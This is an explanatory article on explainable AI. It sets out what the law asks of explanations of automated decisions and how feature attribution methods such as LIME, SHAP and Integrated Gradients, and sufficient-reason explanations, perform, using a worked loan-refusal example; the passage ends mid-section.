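# Which explanations of a machine-learning decision are technically feasible, and how they compare with the explanations people give

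## What an explanation of a decision has to answer

An explanation of a machine-learning decision is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why a computer system produced a particular result, such as why a bank's software turned down one applicant or why a hospital's software flagged one patient but not another. Computer scientists work on producing such accounts under the name of explainable AI, and lawyers argue about who has a right to them. Psychology is also relevant, because the natural standard for a machine's explanation is the kind people give of their own decisions, and those explanations are less accurate than most people assume.

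The software behind such decisions is usually a trained model. A model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns a number, a category or, for a language model, a piece of text. Each input, such as an applicant's income, a pixel in a photograph or a word in a prompt, is called a feature. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the function, which are called parameters. It starts from a large collection of past cases (for a lender, earlier borrowers and whether they repaid) and adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit those cases well. Someone then attaches a decision to the output, often by setting a threshold. A small model may have three or four parameters, while a large neural network has billions, hardly any of which mean anything on their own.

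One very small model will serve as the running example. A lender computes

score = income − 0.5 × debt − 10 × missed payments

with money in thousands, and approves any application that scores 30 or more. Income runs from 0 to 100, debt from 0 to 60 and missed payments from 0 to 3. Ana has an income of 50, owes 30 and has missed one payment. Her score is 50 − 15 − 10 = 25, so the lender refuses her. The whole model is in plain view, which is what makes it useful: anyone can check a proposed explanation of Ana's refusal against the formula.

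### Explanation and disclosure

Publishing a model does not always explain its decisions. For Ana it nearly would, because she can do the sum herself. If the lender used a large neural network, giving her all its parameters would fully disclose the model without explaining its decision.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) based their argument in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* on this distinction. Their working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center examined whether AI systems could give the explanations that American law already demands of people. They pointed out that when we ask a person for reasons, we don't expect a record of the signals between their neurons, and couldn't read one anyway. Similarly, an explanation of a model doesn't have to trace the flow of bits.

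A decision can also be explained without revealing the system's internals. Somebody who has never seen the lender's formula can resubmit Ana's application without the missed payment, see it approved, and learn that the missed payment made the difference. The working group's own example is a lender suspected of using race. An investigator submits the same application with only the race changed and compares the outcomes. If they differ, race played a role, and on the group's reading the law requires no further explanation. The company can investigate for itself whether bad training data or a bad algorithm was at fault. The group thought this eased much of the worry about trade secrets.

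### Five questions

American law is inconsistent about when it requires an explanation. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Under strict liability, a manufacturer gains nothing by explaining a design that injured someone, because the injury alone makes it liable. Before 1969, a couple had to show that one spouse had done wrong before they could divorce; now every state allows divorce without a reason. Doshi-Velez and colleagues noticed that what an explanation must contain varies much less than when the law requires one. It generally has to show whether and how particular factors affected the outcome. From this they derived the principle that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a given input settled or influenced the output. They also derived three questions, at least one of which an explanation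 has to answer.

The most familiar question is "What were the main factors in a decision?" Society often requires decision-makers to consider some factors, such as the child's interests in a custody case, and forbids them to consider others, such as race in a criminal prosecution. The group wanted a list of factors, ideally in order of significance. Even for Ana, that order is not obvious. Her debt took 15 points off the score and her missed payment took off 10, but whether her income of 50 counted for or against her depends on what it is compared with.

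Sometimes people care less about the full list of factors than about whether one of them was decisive, so they ask whether changing that factor would have changed the decision. For Ana's missed payment the answer is yes, because without it she scores 35. The group thought this question most useful when information has both proper and improper uses, as race did in American college admissions. An auditor can change the information and compare the effect with what a proper use would produce.

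The remaining question in the 2017 paper is why two similar-looking cases got different decisions, or two different-looking cases got the same one. Suppose Ben, like Ana, has an income of 50 and one missed payment, but owes 20. He scores 30 and gets his loan, and the difference in debt accounts for the different decisions. The group was worried about a subtler inconsistency. A bank may properly treat income as decisive, but it should not give income much more weight for one applicant than for another who looks much the same. Ana's lender cannot do this because its formula applies the same weights to everyone, but a model in which the effect of income depends on the other features can.

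People ask two more things that these questions leave out. The first is what steps the system took to reach its decision. For Ana, the steps are two multiplications, two subtractions and a comparison with 30. For a neural network, they are a long series of intermediate calculations, which the working group deliberately left out as unnecessary for legal purposes. The steps can still matter, because two systems can reach the same decisions by different steps in every case anyone has tried, and then disagree in a case nobody thought to try.

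People also ask what justifies the result, such as why the lender should deduct 10 points for a missed payment and not 5, or whether it is fair to count one at all. The lender's formula doesn't answer these questions. An answer would need evidence about who repays and a view of what a lender may reasonably hold against a person. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention "reasons or justifications" for an outcome when defining their subject, but none of their three questions is about whether the reasons were good. They treat statistics on a system's overall performance as a separate tool of accountability, which can vindicate or condemn the system as a whole but cannot assign blame for a single decision.

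### What the law now asks

When the working group wrote, the European Union had just settled the text of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the group read it as requiring explanations only in very limited contexts. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since defined the requirement more fully in a case similar to Ana's. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court wanted to know what that meant in practice.

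The Court of Justice answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. Merely communicating an algorithm is not enough. This is close to the working group's position that the factors and the effect of changing them count as an explanation, and that disclosing the algorithm is no substitute. The Court was more concerned about trade secrets than the group had been. It recognized that an explanation might contain them, in which case the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. National law may not rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. The European Commission proposed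 amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them in August 2026 as still under negotiation.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would help Ana, because it requires a lender that turns an applicant down to state its specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains how this applies to lenders with complex models. The reasons must be the principal ones and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a lender may not simply tick the nearest item on a sample form. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet this standard. The lender does not, however, have to explain how a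 factor bears on creditworthiness. Under a companion statute on credit reports, an applicant whose credit score contributed to the refusal must also receive the key factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four, ranked by their effect on it.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew an earlier circular on the same subject, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), and it now labels its web page for the 2023 circular as archived. The statutory duty does not depend on these circulars, which are statements of policy and impose no requirements of their own.

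A newer right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that an organisation took on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 86*). The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers to have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. The right can apply to credit scoring, because the Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, according to the trade association Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

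Ana could not rely on Article 86 yet because the EU had postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, from the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include the classification rule, to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scorers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not change its date. It therefore falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained, while the Omnibus was still a proposal, that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk.

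Some applicants may have to wait longer, because the amended Act, as worded, covers a private lender's system already in service before December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Until the Act covers the lender's system, the GDPR is the more useful of the two European laws for someone in Ana's position.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues observed that society usually wants some sign of error before it makes a decision-maker explain. None of these rules requires such a sign. Applicants may ask simply because they want to know, so lenders need explanations in bulk and cannot prepare them individually for each lawsuit.

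### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of these rules concern one person's case. Computer scientists call an explanation of a single decision a local explanation, as opposed to an explanation of how the system behaves overall. The difference matters because the important factors vary from person to person, even within the same model. One application may be rejected because of payment history and another because of low income.

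A local explanation can be good in two separate ways. Faithfulness is how well it matches what drove the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Ana might accept "Your debts are too high" without question because it is the sort of thing people expect a lender to say.

In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a test of faithfulness that does not depend on how an explanation sounds. They treat the explanation as a second system, separate from the model. Given an input x, the model outputs ŷ. The explanation is a rule, eₓ, simple enough for a person to read, that takes the same input and makes its own prediction, ỹ. It is locally faithful if ỹ equals ŷ at x and the two stay equal under small changes to x. The underlying idea is causal. If a lender tells a refused applicant that his income was the determining factor and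 his income then rises, he can reasonably expect to get the loan.

Two possible explanations of Ana's refusal are that the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment, or that it refuses anyone who owes more than 25. Both give the right result for Ana. The table shows each of her features moved one step down and one step up.

| Ana's application | Score | Lender's decision | Missed-payment rule | Debt rule |
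|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 25 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Income 45 | 20 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Income 55 | 30 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Debt 25 | 27.5 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Debt 35 | 22.5 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| No missed payments | 35 | approve | approve | refuse |
| Two missed payments | 15 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The missed-payment rule matches the lender on five of the six variations and the debt rule on three. The test separates two explanations that Ana might have found equally convincing, and shows which variations each one gets wrong. The working group saw a use for this in regulation, where an authority could require a system to be explainable in a certain proportion of cases, or in certain kinds of context, and allow more complicated logic in the few cases that need it.

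A third rule for the same example, that the lender refuses everybody, is useless as an explanation. Yet it matches on four of the six variations, one more than the debt rule, because most applications close to Ana's also fail. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence on its own. The result also depends on the size of the changes. If Ana's income changes by 4 instead of 5, the missed-payment rule matches on all six variations, because an income of 54 still leaves her a point short. The paper does not specify how small a "small" change is. It requires only that an explanation carry over to related situations. For example, what explains the treatment of a frail, elderly patient should hold for a similar patient who is a little less frail, but need not hold for a young one. Somebody has to decide which cases are related, and whether an explanation passes the test can depend on that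 choice.

### The claim of 2017

Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that it is, for the most part, technically feasible to extract from AI systems the kinds of explanation that the law currently requires of humans, though doing so may sometimes be onerous in practice. They gave two reasons. First, anyone with access to a model can vary its inputs as often as they like and get the same output for the same input every time, which isn't possible with a loan officer. Second, developers already train models to have fairly simple boundaries between decisions, because they don't want a tiny change in the input to change the output wildly. The first reason is true almost by definition for a system like the one Ana's lender uses. The second is an empirical claim about what training produces, and much of the optimism depends on it, because no simple rule will predict the model's output near a case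 where the boundaries are jagged.

The group added the condition that developers prepare the human terms and stored records an explanation will need. They did not want the law to require explanations for devices as simple as a toaster, and they worried that a general duty could burden small companies or push firms towards models that are easy to explain but less accurate. They recommended holding AI systems, for now, to a standard similar to the one for humans.

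They summed up the comparison between the two kinds of decision-maker in a short table, which reads in substance as follows.

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Can explain after the fact | Give reproducible results; feel no social pressure |
| Weaknesses | May be inaccurate and unreliable; feel social pressure | Need engineering in advance, an explicit list of terms, and storage |

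People can explain a decision long after making it, an advantage over machines that they hardly notice. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis at the time can still supply them years later, when the patient sues. With a model, that is possible only if its designers arranged for it. The group thought machines had the advantage in accuracy, because a system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and so avoids the biases that distort human memory. One argument for letting jurors keep their reasons private is that the social pressure of explaining them publicly might push jurors towards popular but legally wrong verdicts. The group saw no need to protect machines in the same way.

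The paper argues for these entries but reports no experiments of its own, so all of them remain open to testing. Some are also dated. The paper discusses systems that approve loans, support doctors, steer cars and recognise faces, none of which can explain its decisions in words. A language model can, and it learned to do so from text that people wrote, often with further training on answers that people preferred. In 2017 the group had no reason to ask whether such a system is free of social pressure, or any more accurate about its own reasons than a person is.

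## Which input features mattered

An attribution assigns each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to one output. Most attribution methods only require running the model on inputs the user chooses, so they work on almost any model, including large neural networks, but the numbers are harder to interpret than to compute.

The simplest method changes one feature at a time to its value in a baseline, which is a reference input used for comparison. Suppose the lender compares Ana with an applicant who has an income of 60, owes 20 and has missed no payments. That applicant scores 50 and Ana scores 25, a gap of 25 points. Giving Ana the baseline income would raise her score by 10, the baseline debt would raise it by 5, and clearing her missed payment would raise it by 10. The contributions are −10, −5 and −10, which add up to the whole gap.

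The contributions add up only because each feature acts separately in the lender's formula. Suppose the lender deducts a further 8 points from anyone who owes more than 25 and has also missed a payment. Ana's score falls to 17, the baseline applicant still scores 50, and the gap is 33. Restoring Ana's debt to 20 gains her 13 points and clearing the missed payment gains her 18, because either change also removes the penalty. With 10 for income, the contributions come to 41, which is 8 more than the gap because the method counts the penalty twice. Giving the baseline applicant Ana's values one at a time instead yields 10, 5 and 10, which leaves out the penalty entirely. Any model in which features interact has this problem.

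### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It generates many random variations of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula g, usually linear, to the results. The fit gives more weight to variations close to the original, so g is the formula that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z stands for each variation, f(z) for the model's output and w(z) for the weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

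Without the penalty, the lender's score is linear, so LIME would recover its coefficients of 1, −0.5 and −10. It would recover the same coefficients for Ben, who got his loan and differs from Ana only in owing 20. This would violate consistency, which Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) define in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* as the requirement that cases with the same explanation get the same decision. They show that LIME does not always meet it.

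The answer also depends on how much the inputs vary. Suppose someone applies LIME to the approve-or-refuse decision and varies Ana's income by up to 2 and her debt by up to 4. The best score any variation can reach is 29, so the lender refuses them all and LIME assigns no effect to either feature. Wider variations would include some approvals and give a different answer.

### Shapley values and SHAP

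In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used his result to build SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the difference between the output and the baseline as the payoff.

The procedure starts with the baseline applicant and switches her features to Ana's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes. In symbols, the contribution of feature i is

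φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where d is the number of features, the sum runs over all d! orders, and P is the set of features that come before i in a given order. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have Ana's values and the others have the baseline's. Many orders put the same set ahead of i, and grouping them gives the more common version,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

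where the sum now runs over every set S that leaves out i. With the penalty in force, Ana's three features have six orders.

| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt before missed payments (3 orders) | −10 | −5 | −18 | −33 |
| Missed payments before debt (3 orders) | −10 | −13 | −10 | −33 |
| Average | −10 | −9 | −14 | −33 |

Whichever of the two comes second triggers the penalty and takes all the blame for it. Averaging splits the 8 points 4 and 4.

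Four requirements force this split. The contributions must add up to the gap, interchangeable features must get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output must get nothing, and the contributions for a sum of two models must be the sums of their separate contributions. The last requirement lets us treat the penalty as a small model of its own. Income doesn't affect the penalty, so it gets nothing. Debt and missed payments are interchangeable, so they must share the 8 points equally. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the general proof works the same way, breaking any model into all-or-nothing pieces like this penalty to prove that Shapley's division is the only one that meets all four requirements.

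The split is a fair way to divide the points, but it could mislead Ana. Either clearing her missed payment or reducing her debt to 25 would remove all 8 points of the penalty, not 4.

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v on each of the 2ᵈ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. A variant called KernelSHAP therefore samples some of the sets and estimates the contributions by weighted regression. Another variant, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of models built from decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

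SHAP also needs a definition of an absent feature. The marginal version fills in an absent feature from the baseline, or from a sample of other people, without regard to the features that are present, so it can create applicants who could hardly exist. The conditional version avoids such applicants by drawing only on people who resemble Ana in the features that are present, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. If younger people missed more payments, for example, Ana's age could receive a contribution even though it isn't in the lender's formula. The two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another.

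### Integrated Gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan designed Integrated Gradients in 2017 for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. The gradient at Ana's own values describes only the effect of small changes to her application, so Integrated Gradients travels in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x and adds up the gradients along the way:

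φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The lender's original formula has the same gradients everywhere, so Integrated Gradients again gives −10, −5 and −10. It would leave the penalty's 8 points unexplained, because the score drops suddenly and has no slope there to add up. The method suits neural networks because their outputs usually have no such jumps.

### The choice of baseline

The formula alone cannot determine whether Ana's income counted for or against her, so that question was left open earlier. The table varies only the baseline's income, keeping its debt at 20 and its missed payments at zero. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both produce the table's numbers for the original formula.

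| Baseline income | Contribution of Ana's income | Contribution of debt | Contribution of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +10 | −5 | −10 |
| 50 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| 60 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| 80 | −30 | −5 | −10 |

Depending on the baseline, Ana's income helps her, makes no difference, ties for the worst factor or is the main factor in the refusal. The model, the application and the decision are the same in every row. American credit law sometimes requires a ranked list of key factors, and the choice of baseline can change which factor comes first.

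The second row is the most misleading, because it shows a contribution of zero for income even though Ana would have got the loan with an extra 5 of income. A zero means only that Ana does not differ from the baseline on that feature, or that the differences cancel out.

Sarpong and Commey give an even smaller example, a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit for the output. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input. They regard both results as correct because each compares the case with a different baseline.

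### The impossibility theorems

People often want to learn from an attribution what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of methods cannot reliably show this. The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not LIME or plain gradients. A method is complete if its contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a group). A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.

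In one example of this problem, three lenders use the same rules for debt and missed payments but different rules for income. The table shows Ana's score at several incomes, without the extra penalty.

| Income | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 50 (Ana's own) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 55 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 60 (baseline) | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Moving from the baseline income to Ana's lowers the score by 10 points at every lender, so any complete and linear method must give income a contribution of −10 in all three cases. Nobody could tell from the attribution which lender Ana was dealing with, even though an extra 5 of income would get her the loan from Lender A, lower her score at Lender B and make no difference at Lender C.

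Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalises this trick. Whatever the model does near the case, they can adjust its behaviour further away, towards the baseline, to give the attribution any value they choose. The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to allow this adjustment, such as ordinary neural networks, so it does not cover the original lender's straight-line formula.

The theorem limits the sum of two success rates. Suppose Ana has a rule for telling from the attribution whether more income would help or hurt. One rate is how often the rule is right when more income helps, and the other is how often it is right when more income hurts. Guessing always gives rates that add up to 100%. For example, flipping a coin gets 50% on each, and always answering "helps" gets 100% and 0%. With a complete and linear method, no rule can guarantee a higher total across all the models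 in the class.

This is a worst-case result, and trained models may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied features by up to a tenth of their range, measured how the output changed, and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. On the five tabular datasets, LIME and plain gradients sometimes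 did much better, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the case. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Ana's income in the second row of the baseline table shows why that inference is unsafe.

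Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, one changes the feature at random n times within the range of interest and looks for any change in the output. If the output can change at a rate of at most L, the features vary within a distance δ, and a change of ε is big enough to matter, the probability of catching a real effect is

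1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5% change in one feature and a threshold of 1% in the output, five runs catch a real effect at least 92% of the time. The cost rises exponentially when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

Direct testing depends on being able to rerun a model freely, so its success supports part of the 2017 claim by Doshi-Velez and colleagues. It takes little computation when the question concerns one feature and a known range, but is much less practical for an open question about a model with thousands of inputs. A search for the smallest change that would reverse a decision builds on the same idea.

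A defender of attribution can reply that SHAP is the wrong tool for Ana's question about more income. SHAP breaks down the 25-point gap from the reference applicant into contributions from each feature, and the theorem doesn't undermine that breakdown. SHAP is also perfectly consistent in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense, because the contributions add up to the output, so two applicants with the same contributions must get the same decision. Sarpong and Commey make a similar case and propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report the baseline and other choices along with the numbers.

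The reply is sound, but it limits what attribution can offer. Someone must choose the baseline and be able to defend it, and the recipient must not treat the result as advice. An attribution also doesn't guarantee that the decision would stay the same if other features changed. That requires the guaranteed explanations described in the next section.

### Reliability in recent tests

Attributions can also vary for reasons that have little to do with the decision. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel then kept the model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it. With three equal-width bands, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions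 each time, and repeated the runs on the exact ages to measure each method's random noise.

The contribution KernelSHAP assigned to age changed by more than its noise in all six versions of the banding. LIME's did so in only two, but LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, so its noise could have hidden a real change. At most 5.8% of people got a different prediction under any banding, while between 45% and 94% got the same prediction but a markedly different SHAP value for age. The ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. A list of the main factors therefore seems more reliable than the sizes of their contributions. Some of the change in SHAP values may be correct, since Patel proves that banding has exactly the same effect on KernelSHAP as giving everyone, including the comparison group, a rounded age.

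*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared pairs of models that perform about equally well and checked whether LIME and SHAP attributions matched the models' sensitivity to changes in their features. Both methods failed in about 14% of the pairs where the test applied. Neither got the direction of change entirely right, although the top features were right in most cases.

Different methods often disagree about the same decision. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found substantial differences between LIME, SHAP and gradient methods applied to the same model, and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models and found that models with matching predictions can still get different attributions. In that case, both attributions can be correct, because two lenders can refuse Ana for different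 reasons.

It is less clear how much to trust methods when they agree. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for comparing TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME visually, with examples that include a German credit dataset. It treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a sign that an analyst should examine the case before acting on the prediction. That is a sensible warning system, but agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give Ana's income a contribution of zero when both use a baseline income of 50.

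Both LIME and SHAP query the model with unrealistic inputs, such as combinations of features that no applicant has. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this to make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

### Language models

The problem of unrealistic inputs is worse for text. Ana's income can be set to a baseline value of 60, but no average word can replace "not" in "the film was not good". Deleting "not" reverses the meaning instead of removing information. Replacing it with a blank or a random word produces a sentence unlike those in the training data, so the change in output may only reflect how the model handles strange text.

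Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text, but a small change in the output doesn't prove that the model ignored those sentences when they were there. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attributions by removing the selected sentences from a model's input and measuring how much of the original output remained. The measured effect was limited for every method, because a language model can still write plausible text from what it learned in training.

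Researchers can avoid editing text by working with quantities inside the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one sentence. Researchers call these numbers features too, though they are internal to the model, unlike the input features discussed so far.

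Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to tell from these internal features whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' outputs. To test the features' actual effects, they increased 116 of them individually inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. If SHAP were faithful to GPT-2, its scores would correspond to these effects.

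| Correlation between SHAP and the measured effect | Linear classifier | Neural-network classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | +0.256 | +0.279 |
| Direction of effect | −0.054 | −0.157 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match with the measured effects. SHAP was modestly able to identify which internal features mattered, but it showed no detectable ability to identify the direction of their effects, since neither correlation for direction was statistically significant. The linear classifier's weights did better on direction, with a correlation of +0.410. For the neural-network classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects. This is direct evidence against relying on agreement between methods as a sign of accuracy.

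These SHAP values were averages over many sentences. In a separate test on single sentences, SHAP values computed for each sentence predicted direction better than the averages did, but the correlations were still only +0.144 and +0.094. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways, and SHAP identified the internal features that had changed much better after additions than after deletions. It scored 0.792 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, but 0.520 when they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time after those deletions.

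An important limitation is that SHAP explained the classifiers, while the researchers measured effects on GPT-2 itself. SHAP may have described the classifiers accurately, but the mismatch still matters because anyone who explains a complicated system through a simpler stand-in runs the same risk.

### Models trained to be explained

Developers can also change the model to make it better suited to attribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, Guide Labs, 2026) sets two main conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement requires the attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Validity requires training to have prepared the model for the altered inputs involved.

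Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learned by restoring words hidden behind a mask symbol. Because this symbol appeared constantly in training, it is a natural baseline for "no information here". Most language models learn only to predict the next word, and their training includes no such symbol. Madsen and colleagues run Integrated Gradients from the mask to the actual word.

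This does much to ensure validity, although the path between the two ends passes through blends of mask and word that training did not include. Agreement is more doubtful for individual words. If two words matter only in combination, Integrated Gradients can split the credit equally between them, as it did for the two multiplied inputs, while masking either one would remove the whole effect. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures how well a word's score predicts the effect of masking it. A trained mask may be most useful for the simplest method, which is to mask one word, run the model again and record the difference. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution this way before using Integrated Gradients to compute it.

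Steerling also passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, such as topics or writing styles. The score for each possible next word is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so removing one concept's contribution at this layer changes the score by exactly that amount. In the final version, concepts accounted for about 89% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes concepts that the model learned on its own and that have no human label.

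The final version of Steerling averaged 33.6% on six standard benchmarks, against 55.4% for Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size and 27.9% for the older Llama 2. Madsen and colleagues estimate that comparable open models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training as Steerling, so these scores do not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. When they trained matched models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

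## Which features were enough to settle the decision

Ana can learn from an attribution that her missed payment took 10 points off her score, but not whether it was enough to get her refused whatever else her application contained. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an explanation that answers this kind of question. A journal's software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else in it.

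Computer scientists call such a set of features a sufficient reason. If f is the model and x is the case, a set of features S is a sufficient reason when

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on the features in S.

The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, because fixing every feature leaves nothing to vary, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any of its features would mean it no longer guarantees the decision, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. A minimal reason is not always a smallest one, because a quite different set with fewer features might also guarantee the decision.

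### Freeing one feature at a time

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard way to find a minimal reason. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its actual value. It then frees each feature in turn and uses a checker to test whether any values of the free features could change the decision. If the checker proves that none could, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient reason.

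For a refusal by Ana's lender, the checker only has to give each free feature its most favourable value (an income of 100, no debt or no missed payments) and see whether the score reaches 30. Suppose Ben, who got his loan earlier, applies for another after his income has fallen to 30 and his debt has risen to 30. He still has one missed payment. His score is now 5, so the lender refuses him.

| Features set free | Ana's best possible score | Ben's best possible score |
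|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 75 |
| Debt | 40 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 35 | 15 |
| Debt and missed payments | 50 | 30 |

Ana is only 5 points short, and changing any one of her features could make up the difference, so her only sufficient reason is her entire application. This is correct but tells her nothing new. Ben is 25 points short, so he gets a shorter explanation. With a model like this one, people who just miss the threshold tend to get the longest explanations, although they may have the most reason to ask.

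For Ben, the algorithm has to keep income fixed. If it next tests whether debt can be freed, it can, because his best score is then 20. It can't free missed payments as well, because his best score would then be exactly 30 and the lender would approve him. The result is {income, missed payments}. If the algorithm tests missed payments before debt, the result is {income, debt}. These are Ben's only two minimal reasons, and the order of testing determines which one he gets.

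The guarantee also depends on which values the checker considers. Within the narrow ranges of the LIME example, where no change to Ana's income or debt gets her the loan, the missed payment alone would be a sufficient reason. Her explanation would shrink from three features to one, even though her application and the model stayed the same. Anyone who gives her the shorter explanation should also tell her the ranges within which it holds.

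### The link with changes that reverse a decision

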